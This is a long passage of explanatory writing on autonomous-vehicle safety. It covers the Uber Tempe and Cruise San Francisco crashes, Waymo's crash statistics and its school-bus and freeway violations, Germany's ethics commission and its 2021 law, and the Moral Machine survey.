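The delay probably mattered less than its notoriety suggests. When it began, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg. Braking at a constant 7 metres per second squared from there would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 18. But Uber limited how quickly braking could build up, so the car would still have hit her at roughly 35 mph. The car lost far more of its chance to slow down in the 4.4 seconds before the delay, when the sensors had detected her but the software kept predicting her path incorrectly.

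The Volvo also had a factory-fitted emergency braking system that could detect pedestrians, but Uber designed its own system to switch it off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, assuming perfect sensors. Its braking system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These results deserve some caution because Volvo was assessing its own product, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, also restaged the crash on a closed course with a dummy. The standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

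None of this was a malfunction, and the car's system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip. The failures on the night were the unstable classifications, the driver's inattention and Herzberg's decision to cross in front of an approaching car, possibly because of the methamphetamine in her blood. Uber had chosen everything else beforehand: the erased histories, the missing goal, the one-second delay, the lack of braking to mitigate a crash and the disabled Volvo system.

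### A safety driver who was not supervising

The woman in the driver's seat was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. She looked down again about 6 seconds before impact and looked up about one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg and braked 0.7 seconds afterwards.

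According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had between 2 and 4 seconds to start reacting in time to prevent the crash. It named the Uber driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight. Studies consistently show that people are bad at monitoring automated systems, and that they get worse as the system fails less often. This driver had completed the same loop 73 times with the software driving.

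Uber had made the problem worse about five months earlier, when it cut the crew from two people to one so that it could run more cars. Cameras recorded the drivers, but supervisors rarely looked at the footage, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber identified 18 drivers who had used their phones, and dismissed nine of them. The driver in the Tempe crash had working controls and a clear view of the road, so she could supervise the car closely, but only if she was watching. Uber had decided in advance that the driver would intervene, just as it had decided on the one-second delay, and this gave her a job that people were known to do badly.

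Arizona had decided very little in advance. Companies did not need to apply to test cars there, and the state's 2015 order required only that someone be able to direct the car if necessary. A new order, issued 17 days before the crash, required companies testing cars with nobody inside to state that the cars could reach a minimal risk condition. Uber had a driver on board, so it did not have to submit that statement.

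### What changed after Tempe

Uber stopped all its road tests the next day, and Arizona's governor suspended its testing a week later. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had changed nearly every setting described above. The software now kept an object's history when the label changed, and it could predict that a pedestrian meant to cross at any point on the road. Uber removed the one-second delay, let the car brake hard to make a crash less severe, and raised the limit on how quickly braking could increase, from 5 to 20 metres per second cubed. It also moved its radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo which system would take priority, so Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

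Uber's later tests were safer partly because the cars operated in a much narrower range of conditions. By November 2019, Uber was testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph, with two people in each car and a camera system that sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds.

Regulators did less. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require a risk plan from every company and have experts review it before allowing tests. It criticised the state for taking no steps towards this since the crash. It also asked NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, to require companies to submit safety assessments, which were then voluntary.

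Prosecutors did not charge Uber, which quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to Streetsblog SF's *Uber's Software Flaws Led to Fatal Crash* (2019). The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. Simpson and Müller would hold an engineer responsible for building below a required standard, but hardly any standard applied here. Uber sold its self-driving division to Aurora, another developer, in December 2020.

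### San Francisco: two collisions and a second movement

Cruise's car had no passengers and no safety driver. After the crash, Cruise (2024) released two investigations it had commissioned. The engineering firm Exponent carried out the technical one, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel examined how Cruise dealt with regulators. Exponent depended on Cruise for its data, and the public version of its report is heavily redacted. Koopman (2024) combined the two timelines in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* and advises treating both reports as the most favourable picture Cruise could present.

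At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, the Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light. A woman stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against a "Do Not Walk" signal, 7.9 seconds before the Cruise car hit her. In the 2.6 seconds she took to cross its lane, the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because its software predicted that she would be gone when it arrived. Koopman thinks speeding up may have broken California's traffic law, which requires drivers approaching someone in a crosswalk to slow down or do whatever else is needed to protect them.

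The woman then stopped in the Nissan's lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. Cruise's software was tracking both her and the Nissan, and their predicted paths were consistent with a collision. But it checked only whether either would cross the Cruise car's path, not whether they would hit each other, so Cruise had also left out a situation.

The Nissan, whose driver later fled, hit the pedestrian at 21.7 mph, 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. She tumbled over the Nissan's bonnet and roof and landed in the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her. The Cruise car sent its first braking command 0.25 seconds before impact and was still doing 18.6 mph when it struck her.

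Exponent calculated that a braking command 0.78 seconds before impact would have kept the driverless car from hitting the pedestrian. A human driver could not have done this, because people take 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night. Exponent also concluded that the car might not have been able to avoid her even if it had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. That is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own figures, which leave about 2.1 seconds between the first collision and the last moment for braking. Software that treated a pedestrian being hit in the next lane as a reason to brake would probably have stopped the car in time.

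The events after the impact were worse and easier to prevent. The car's left front wheel ran over the woman, and the car stopped 1.78 seconds after first touching her. One-twentieth of a second later it began to move again, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. It came to its final stop 8.8 seconds after the impact.

### Why the car pulled over

According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), the software in its cars made them either pull over or stay put after a collision, depending on what the car had hit, which part of the car was involved and how severe the impact seemed. After a frontal impact in these circumstances, the car should have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was.

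The software recorded a side impact instead. The woman was so low and close to the car that the car's body blocked most of the laser sensors' view of her. Just before the collision, the sensors could detect only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car. It treated a side impact as less severe, and the car was therefore programmed to stop in the outermost lane.

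The car was already in the outermost lane, so it should have stayed where it was. But its digital map had the edge of the lane marked wrongly, so the software did not accept the spot as a stopping place and drove on to find another. The designers had not been cautious about where the car was, only about what it might have hit. Cruise's collision rules treated any object other than a motor vehicle as a vulnerable person, so, unlike in Tempe, unstable classification did not cause the wrong response.

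The car stopped because of a rule unrelated to pedestrians. The woman's body was resisting the car's motion, one rear wheel's rotation no longer matched the others', and the software treated this as a fault that required a stop. Quinn Emanuel was told that without the fault, the car might have kept looking for a place to pull over for up to 100 feet. One of the car's cameras had the woman's feet and lower legs in view throughout the movement.

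Pulling over is usually right after a collision, because most collisions are minor and a car that stays in a traffic lane can be hit from behind or hold up an ambulance. Cruise had a particular reason to avoid stopping in traffic, because its stranded cars had blocked streets and obstructed emergency crews, and San Francisco officials had complained. Koopman suggests this criticism may have influenced the design.

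Dragging someone is far worse than blocking a lane for a minute, and as with the medical referral threshold, the right cut-off depends on how bad each mistake is. If dragging someone is a thousand times as bad, the car should stay put whenever the probability that somebody is underneath exceeds about 0.1 per cent. The probability is surely higher than that when the car has just hit something its software treats as a person and can no longer locate that person.

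Engineers design fallbacks for moments when something has gone wrong, which is also when the software's picture of its surroundings is least reliable. Cruise's rule for a frontal collision was sound, but it did not help once the software had misidentified the collision. Covering more situations, as Uber did, would not have fixed that. A safer rule would keep the car still unless it had positive evidence that moving was harmless. Koopman proposes a similar rule, in which the car should not move after a collision until it has located every vulnerable person nearby, including anyone who might be underneath, and should wait briefly for remote staff to look.

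That kind of escalation was possible. Cruise's remote assistants in Arizona connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over without waiting for them. Koopman also argues that Cruise removed its safety drivers too early, and that one on board could have prevented the dragging. An alert driver who had felt the impact could at least have cut short the seven seconds of dragging, though the Tempe crash shows that a safety driver may not be alert.

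### How Cruise's programme ended

Cruise's engineers asked the next day whether to take the fleet off the road until they had a fix. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, reportedly called the crash an "edge case", and he and the chief operating officer kept the cars running. Three weeks later, Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimated one collision with a risk of serious injury for every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise's cars had driven just over five million miles in total. At those rates, the chance of at least one such collision over that distance is about 5 to 39 per cent, which is not remote for a company planning to expand to new cities.

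The company's dealings with officials damaged it at least as much as the crash did. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met regulators on 3 October. Staff planned to rely on the full video to show what had happened, and they did not mention the dragging aloud. In three of the meetings that day, poor internet connections probably kept officials from seeing the video properly. Cruise also kept telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately after the impact, when its leaders knew it had not. The law firm Quinn Emanuel found poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but no proof of intent to mislead them. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, points out that GM was also the firm's client, and that the firm wrote nothing about GM's internal discussions.

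California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise halted its driverless cars everywhere two days later. NHTSA had opened an investigation into whether the cars were careful enough around pedestrians. In November Cruise recalled the collision software on all 950 of its driverless systems. Cruise said that with the update the car would have stayed still on 2 October instead of moving a second time. The recall did not cover the car's acceleration towards a woman in a crosswalk or its failure to anticipate the Nissan's collision.

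Vogt resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine executives and laid off 24 per cent of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work in December 2024.

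## Waymo's robotaxis: fewer injuries and repeated rule failures

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, has driven more than fifty times as far as Cruise did with nobody in the driver's seat. It reports 271.3 million such miles through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Over that distance its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. But its cars also kept driving past stopped school buses and into closed freeway work zones, and in November 2026 California barred them from its freeways.

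### How Waymo counts crashes

Waymo counts its crashes using the reports that NHTSA requires from every company operating automated cars. It includes a crash if anyone in the robotaxi, in another vehicle or on foot was allegedly injured, no matter who was at fault. It excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car or its car was legally parked, because police statistics exclude human-driven cars in those situations.

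The human crash rates are harder to calculate. Waymo's analysts start with police-reported crashes and estimated mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where the company operates. They exclude freeways, where Waymo has driven too little for a comparison. Because dense districts have more crashes per mile than quiet ones, they weight each area's human crash rate by the share of Waymo's driving done there. Finally, they add an allowance for injury crashes that nobody reported to the police, which NHTSA estimates at 32 per cent of all injury crashes.

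This gives 3.77 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers and 0.67 for Waymo. The allowance for unreported crashes raises the human rate by nearly half, so it is an obvious possible source of bias. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.6 and Waymo's would still be 74 per cent lower. That comparison would also be unfair to Waymo, which has to report an injury whether or not anybody called the police.

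The advantage varies a lot with the type of crash:

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

Front-to-rear collisions make up nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes. In most of them, another vehicle probably ran into the robotaxi, and better driving software can only partly prevent such crashes.

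### Checks on the figures

Waymo's own researchers developed these methods, and a journal published them after peer review. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covered 56.7 million miles through January 2025. It found significantly fewer crashes with injuries, with suspected serious injuries and with airbag deployments than human drivers had. Waymo did not do significantly worse than human drivers in any of the eleven crash types studied. The 82 per cent figure comes from applying the same methods to nearly five times the mileage. Waymo publishes its list of crashes and its mileage in each area, so outsiders can repeat the calculation.

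Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, made a separate comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. They read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one, rather than estimating how many crashes people fail to report. Only 22 per cent qualified, even counting the doubtful cases. For Waymo's driverless cars, that left 64 crashes in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, a rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers. The rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower, almost exactly the same as Waymo's own result.

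Teoh and colleagues also found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 per cent less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars only 40 per cent less often than they ran into the back of human-driven ones, and that smaller difference could be due to chance. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types across all the companies that report to NHTSA, without using mileage. Its results fit the large falls in junction and single-vehicle crashes.

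The two sets of figures differ more for San Francisco. Waymo's adjusted human rate there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. The allowance for unreported crashes explains only a small part of the gap. Much of the rest presumably arises because Teoh and colleagues included Oakland and other surrounding areas, whereas Waymo gave most weight to the crowded streets where its cars drive. Waymo's cars had 90 per cent fewer injury crashes in the city than human drivers in Waymo's own analysis, and still had 76 per cent fewer when compared with the lower human rate.

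Not all of the reduction in injuries is due to driving, because nearly half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues analysed had nobody inside to be hurt. But empty cars cannot explain most of the reduction, because airbag deployments, which do not depend on whether anyone is in the Waymo car, fell by 82 per cent too.

A more important limit is that the human average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Beating that average is easier than matching the competent driver that the UN rules use as their standard. Waymo says it cannot calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said in its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but that federal data are too poor to monitor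 a large expansion continuously. Companies must report their crashes to NHTSA but not their mileage, and Waymo's competitors publish little or no mileage data.

### Injuries and deaths

Americans died on the roads in 2025 at a rate of 1.10 per 100 million vehicle miles, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*. At that rate, 271.3 million miles would bring

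2.713 × 1.10 ≈ 3 deaths.

If deaths occur independently, a fleet exactly as dangerous as the average human driver would have about a 5 per cent chance (e⁻³) of covering that distance without a death, and a 20 per cent chance of causing no more than one. A record with no deaths would therefore only just count as evidence of a lower death rate, and a single death would leave it unclear whether the rate was lower.

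Injuries are far more common. Human drivers would have had about 1,020 injury crashes over the same distance, give or take a few dozen by chance. Waymo had about 180, a difference too large to be due to chance.

The national death rate is a rough guide because it includes freeways and country roads. On city streets in the areas that Teoh and colleagues studied, 4,895 human-driven vehicles were in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles. At that rate, about six human-driven vehicles would be in fatal crashes over the distance Waymo has driven. Even if Waymo had only two fatal crashes, the difference would not be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Waymo therefore groups deaths with serious injuries instead of comparing them separately. It had 3 crashes in this combined category, where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo's cars very probably kill fewer people too,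 but this is inferred from the injury figures and has not yet been measured.

### School buses

On 22 September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta slowed for a stopped school bus and then drove past it. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. The Austin school district then reported 19 similar incidents, which its bus cameras had recorded. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals, and to stay stopped so that children can cross.

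Waymo's filing to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), describes cars that stopped, or were stopping, for school buses and then moved off before the bus had turned off its red lights or pulled in its stop arm. The software had a rule for stopping, but its method for deciding when the stop was over failed. The report also mentions features that keep the cars from impeding priority vehicles. If those features made the cars move off, one advance rule was overriding another. Cruise's taxi had also stopped after its collision and then moved when it should have stayed put.

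Waymo released new software on 5 November and wrote to the district that day to reassure it. The district's lawyer replied that five of the 19 violations had happened since that letter, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. She asked Waymo to stop operating at the times when children travel to and from school. On 24 November, NHTSA official Topka (2025) asked the company in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it had stopped or planned to.

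Waymo filed a recall on 10 December. In American law, a recall is a formal notice that a product has a safety defect and that the maker will fix it, and a software fix need not involve a workshop. Waymo owned all the affected cars, 3,067 according to the NTSB, and had already installed the fix. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* reported that the recall covered only software released from 20 August up to the November update, which suggests that an earlier update introduced the fault. The problem may be older, though, since Education Week (2026) reported nine violations in Atlanta from May 2025 onwards.

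Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, promised further analysis and "necessary fixes" in a statement published in Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025). The company tested its software on Austin's buses that month. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that another car illegally passed a bus on 12 January 2026, bringing the district's count to 24. The district was still asking Waymo to keep its cars off the road at school travel times, and on 23 January the NTSB opened its own investigation.

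### Freeways

Waymo had opened freeways to its driverless cars in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). On 18 May 2026 some of the cars drove into active construction zones. Waymo stopped freeway trips, and in June it filed a recall describing more than a dozen times that its cars had entered closed freeway work zones. By 29 July the cars were returning to freeways, according to *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026).

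On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to get past California Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Video showed an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

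On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) changed Waymo's permit to bar its driverless cars from the state's freeways. It found that these operations "pose an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering zones where people and equipment were at work. In KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026), a DMV spokesman said this had happened despite the restrictions and corrections that followed incidents in May. To return to the freeways, Waymo must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

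The order applies only in California, but Waymo stopped driverless freeway trips in Phoenix, Miami and Austin as well. It continued to carry passengers on ordinary streets and to test on freeways with trained staff at the wheel. As of 18 November the DMV had given no date for a decision.

Waymo replied that the recent incidents had caused no collisions or injuries and that it was working with the state to resume freeway driving, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). Potter reports that Waymo also called them "largely isolated incidents", which is hard to accept after more than a dozen entries before June and three more cars in one closure in November.

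In earlier disputes Waymo has pointed to its overall safety record. Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state highway safety officials, made a similar case when the IIHS study came out in July, telling Smart Cities Dive that people should judge the technology by data from millions of miles and not by "a single viral video". This is sound advice about ordinary streets, but the Waymo and IIHS comparisons both leave out freeways, so neither is evidence against the DMV's finding. That finding was also based on a series of incidents rather than one video.

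### The same mistake in every car

Waymo's cars can have a low injury rate and still break traffic rules repeatedly, because most violations hurt nobody. Suppose that each illegal pass of a school bus has a one-in-a-thousand chance of injuring a child. The 24 violations in Austin would then add 0.024 expected injuries to a record of about 180 injury crashes, too few to show up in any crash rate. The rule exists to prevent a rare and terrible outcome, and cars would break it many times before that outcome appeared in the statistics. A regulator therefore has to count violations as well as crashes.

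Cars in a fleet are also more likely than separate drivers to repeat each other's mistakes. Suppose a badly marked closure would fool one human driver in a hundred. If three drivers judge it independently, the probability that all three go in is one in a million. But if one of three cars with the same software and map goes in, the other two probably will too. Cars across a city will tend to make the same error wherever the same conditions occur, until somebody changes the software.

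Because its cars share software, Waymo can also revise a rule in every car within a short time, whereas nobody can retrain all the human drivers in Austin overnight. Through recalls and updates, the company can decide again in advance what its cars may do, this time knowing what went wrong.

It is hard to find out whether the new rule works. Waymo could have staged encounters with buses before its November release, as it did in December, but a test covers only the situations that somebody thinks to stage. Results from the road come in slowly. If cars across a city illegally pass a bus about once a week on average, there is a 14 per cent chance of two weeks without a violation even if the update changed nothing, so two such weeks are weak evidence that it worked. Austin lacked even that evidence, because the five further violations came within three weeks of the update.

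### Narrowing the operating domain

A regulator that doubts a repair can restrict where and when the cars drive until the company proves the repair works. In 2023, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits altogether. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced rules in April that allow the department to limit a fleet's size or the locations, speeds and weather in which it operates. With the freeway order, the DMV could remove the hazard it had identified and leave the rest of the service running.

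Such a limit is also much easier for the software to follow. A car can follow the rule "stay out of closed work zones" only if it recognises the closure, which the cars had failed to do. It needs only its position and a map to stay off the freeway. Similarly, it needs only a clock and a calendar to avoid school travel times, as the Austin district requested. Both rules can be applied without anyone understanding why the software went wrong.

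The April rules also let emergency officials close an area to driverless cars at short notice by sending the company a message. The company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes of receiving it. The software can then follow a boundary on a map instead of interpreting a scene it might misread, although somebody has to send the message first. Police can now issue a notice to the company when one of its cars breaks a traffic law, which should give the state a fuller count of violations that cause no crash.

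Restricting robotaxis can lead to more injuries if people make the same trips in more dangerous cars. According to Waymo, human drivers in Austin have 3.25 injury crashes per million miles, while its own cars have 0.52. If average drivers took over Waymo's trips at school travel times, there would be about one more injury crash for every 370,000 miles. That is a reason to keep restrictions narrow, for example by barring the cars only from streets with bus stops at those hours. The difference in crash rates is a weaker reason to allow them on freeways, because Waymo has not yet published a comparison with human drivers there.

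## Rules written for driverless cars: unavoidable crashes and safe distances

Uber, Cruise and Waymo wrote their own rules about jaywalkers, collisions and school buses, and outsiders learned most of the details only after something had gone wrong. Others have tried to settle openly how driverless cars from every manufacturer should behave. In Germany, a government commission considered what a car may do when it cannot avoid hurting someone, and parliament then passed a law on the subject. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and elsewhere used a website to ask millions of people the same kind of question. Three researchers at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, worked out how much room a car must leave to avoid causing a crash.

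### The German ethics commission

Germany's transport minister appointed the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving in 2016. Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge, chaired it, and its 14 members included philosophers, lawyers, a bishop, the president of the national motorists' club and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. Its report (2017) set out 20 rules, several of them about dilemmas in which a car must do one of two harmful things.

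The commission's example is a car on a hillside road that detects children playing ahead. A human driver could steer over the edge and die, or carry on and risk killing the children. In an automated car, a programmer would have made that choice in advance. Even if the programmer chose well, the commission was uneasy that somebody else would have decided, in general terms and without seeing the situation, whether the person in the car lived or died. That worry is fair for owners who would otherwise drive themselves, but weaker for taxi passengers, who have always depended on somebody else's decisions.

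The commission's main recommendation was that engineers should keep cars out of dilemmas through better sensors and brakes, defensive driving and, where necessary, limits on where the cars may go. For the crashes that remain, it ranked people above animals and property. It knew this ranking could go wrong, since damage to a road tanker might cause an oil spill, and other damage could cut off a city's electricity. It adopted the rule anyway because engineers could build it into cars and it would prevent the most harm in most cases.

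Choosing between people is harder. The commission prohibited "any distinction based on personal features", such as age, gender or physical condition. It also prohibited offsetting victims against one another, but accepted that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".

To explain this apparent contradiction, the commission started from a 2006 judgment in which Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law allowing the air force to shoot down hijacked airliners. The court held that the state may not kill innocent passengers to save other people, because that would treat the passengers as mere instruments. The commission thought a programmer's position was different, because nobody knows who the victims will be when the program is written. If the program reduces every road user's risk equally, it was also in the interests of the person it eventually kills.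 The commission compared this with compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand.

Francis and Karhu's case for giving all three patients the drug has the same structure and also works only if the odds favour everyone. A rule to swerve away from groups and towards lone pedestrians would save lives overall. But people who usually walk alone would bear more of the risk than those who walk in groups, so the rule would probably fail the commission's test.

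The commission still refused to conclude that a car may kill one person to save several. Its members could not agree on cases in which several people are already in danger and the only question is how many to save. They also held that nobody has a duty to give up their own life for others, and that people who create traffic risks must not sacrifice people who have no part in them. The passenger on the hillside road therefore has no duty to go over the edge. The car also must not run down the children, if children playing in a road count as uninvolved, so the programmer still doesn't know which action to program.

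The commission thought nobody could program a car to handle genuine dilemmas in a way that was ethically beyond question. A court can decide afterwards that a driver who killed someone in an emergency acted unlawfully but excusably, whereas a programmer cannot write that judgment into the software in advance. This is true, but without a rule from the commission, the manufacturer has to decide what the car will do in these cases.

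### What the 2021 law requires

Germany's law on autonomous driving, in force since 28 July 2021, allows Level 4 vehicles to operate without a driver in areas that the authorities have approved. According to the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2021), every such vehicle must have a system that avoids accidents and reduces damage, and that gives human life the highest priority when an accident is unavoidable. If the system cannot avoid harm to people, it must not apply "any further weighting on the basis of personal characteristics".

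Parliament adopted the commission's ranking of people above property and its ban on choosing victims by age or sex. It left out the ban on offsetting victims against one another and the protection for uninvolved people. A manufacturer could argue that hitting one pedestrian instead of three reduces damage, and a lawyer could reply that the 2006 judgment forbids it.

In its 2021 bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*, the German government argued that lawmakers could never list every dilemma, so a general rule would guide programmers better. *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, a law article that questions Germany's ambition to be an international model, calls the result "(non-)regulation".

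Checking that a car complies with the ban is also hard. An inspector can confirm that the conventional code doesn't use age. But if a trained network recognises adults sooner than children, the car will brake later for a child, even though nobody has given the child's life less weight. Inspectors could find this by testing how early the car detects people of different ages and sizes.

Most of the law's technical requirements concern more ordinary situations. Suppose a broken-down lorry blocks a lane beside a solid white line. A human driver would check for oncoming traffic and cross the line. Under the bill, a driverless car that can continue only by breaking a traffic rule must go into a minimal risk condition. It then proposes a manoeuvre to a "technical supervisor", a person who can approve it or switch the car off remotely. The supervisor need not watch continuously and may look after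 several cars. The car must reject any manoeuvre from the supervisor that would endanger people, and must also go into a minimal risk condition if its secure radio link fails.

The ordinance that implements the law (reproduced on the website Verkehrslexikon) requires supervisors to have a technical qualification and training from the manufacturer. After a car has gone into a minimal risk condition, the supervisor must find out why before letting it continue. If this rule had applied in San Francisco and covered the Cruise car's first stop, the car would have had to stay still until somebody had looked into the collision. But the ordinance also requires that a stopped car that endangers traffic be removed immediately and investigated afterwards. A German supervisor could therefore face the same choice as Cruise, between blocking a road and moving the car too soon.

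Few vehicles have tested these rules. *Autonomes Fahren*, a May 2026 review by the German parliament's research service, found that companies had not introduced Level 3 or Level 4 systems on any significant scale. Mercedes-Benz and BMW had announced early that year that they would drop their Level 3 systems because of high costs and low demand. Level 4 vehicles were running mainly in local trials, so there have been few opportunities to apply the clause on unavoidable harm.

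### The Moral Machine

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues asked the public about the same dilemmas in *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018). Their website showed visitors pictures of a driverless car whose brakes had failed. The car could stay on course or swerve, and different characters would die in each case. The characters included children, pregnant women, old people, doctors, executives, homeless people, criminals, dogs and cats. Visitors chose between the two outcomes in 13 dilemmas per session. The site collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

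The dilemmas varied in nine ways, including how many characters were in danger, their age and sex, whether they were in the car or on the road, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. Because the website combined these features at random, the researchers could estimate how much each one mattered, averaged over the others. Visitors' strongest preferences were for saving people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They were 49 percentage points more likely to spare younger characters than older ones, which means that when one group or the other had to die, they spared the younger about 75 per cent of the time. Although they generally favoured people over animals, they spared dogs more often than criminals. They had weaker preferences for saving people who were crossing legally, people of high social status, the physically fit and women.

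Preferences also differed between regions. The researchers grouped 130 countries by their patterns of answers and found three clusters:

| Cluster | Main members | How its answers differed |
|---|---|---|
| Western | North America and much of Europe | Preference for the young between those of the other clusters |
| Eastern | Several Asian and Middle Eastern countries, including Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia | Weakest preference for the young |
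| Southern | Latin America, France and some territories with French ties | Strongest preference for the young, weaker preference for people over pets, stronger preference for women |

In poorer countries with weaker legal institutions, visitors were also more lenient towards pedestrians who crossed illegally.

A car that acted on the preference for the young would break German law, because it would give a child's life more weight than a pensioner's. The National Academy of Engineering's *The Ethics of Automation* (2018) reports a talk in which Joichi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, contrasted the German commission's rule with a web poll in which people favoured saving children. Ito added that people accepted sacrificing one person to save more, but did not think the government should regulate that decision.

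One reason to spare the young is that a child who dies usually loses more years than an old person does. Another is that everybody is young once, so a permanent rule in favour of the young could reduce everyone's risk of dying early. But people who are already old when the rule is introduced would face the added risk without ever having had the benefit.

German traffic law requires drivers to slow down and be ready to brake near children and old or frail people, and driverless cars must comply with it too. A car may therefore take someone's age into account to avoid a crash, but not to choose whom to hit.

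The answers are weak evidence of what a car ought to do. Visitors chose to take part, many were young, male and university-educated, and their answers affected no one. A representative sample would remove some of these problems, but a majority can still prefer something unjust. Visitors favoured sparing executives over homeless people, for example, and hardly anyone thinks carmakers should act on that. If cars followed regional preferences, how well they protected an old person would depend on the country. Regulators can use a survey to learn which rules the public will find hard to accept, but Awad and colleagues did not argue that policymakers had to follow the majority.

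### Are such dilemmas too rare to matter?

Engineers often object that real cars hardly ever face these choices. Martins Martinho (2022), in *Empirical Essays in Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, compared academic papers on driverless cars with the industry's own reports. Trolley problems dominated the papers. The companies alluded to extreme situations but did not discuss trolley problems directly, and they relied on traffic rules and collision-avoidance software.

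A stronger objection to rules for choosing a victim than the rarity of such crashes, which still matter across a whole fleet, is that cars seldom have the information they would need. The software has to determine that the car cannot stop in time, who would die on each possible path, and that the car will follow the path chosen. The German commission acknowledged in 2017 that no car could yet predict the effects of a crash so reliably. In Tempe, Uber's software never classified Elaine Herzberg as a pedestrian, so a rule based on age would have been useless. Uber's car and Cruise's each hit one person and needed to respond better to that person, not choose between victims.

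Cars do constantly distribute smaller risks, though. The philosopher Patrick Lin, who spoke at the same forum as Ito, described a car driving between a school bus and a cyclist. If it moves slightly away from one, it becomes more likely to hit the other. The bus may be full of children, but the cyclist has much less protection. Lin warned that "programmed decisions are premeditated decisions", which law and ethics treat differently from decisions made on the spot.

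The German clause on personal characteristics doesn't apply here, because no harm is unavoidable yet. An ordinary traffic rule settles part of the question by requiring drivers in German towns to leave at least 1.5 metres when they overtake a cyclist. A car can measure that distance far more reliably than it can estimate somebody's age.

### A formula for following distance

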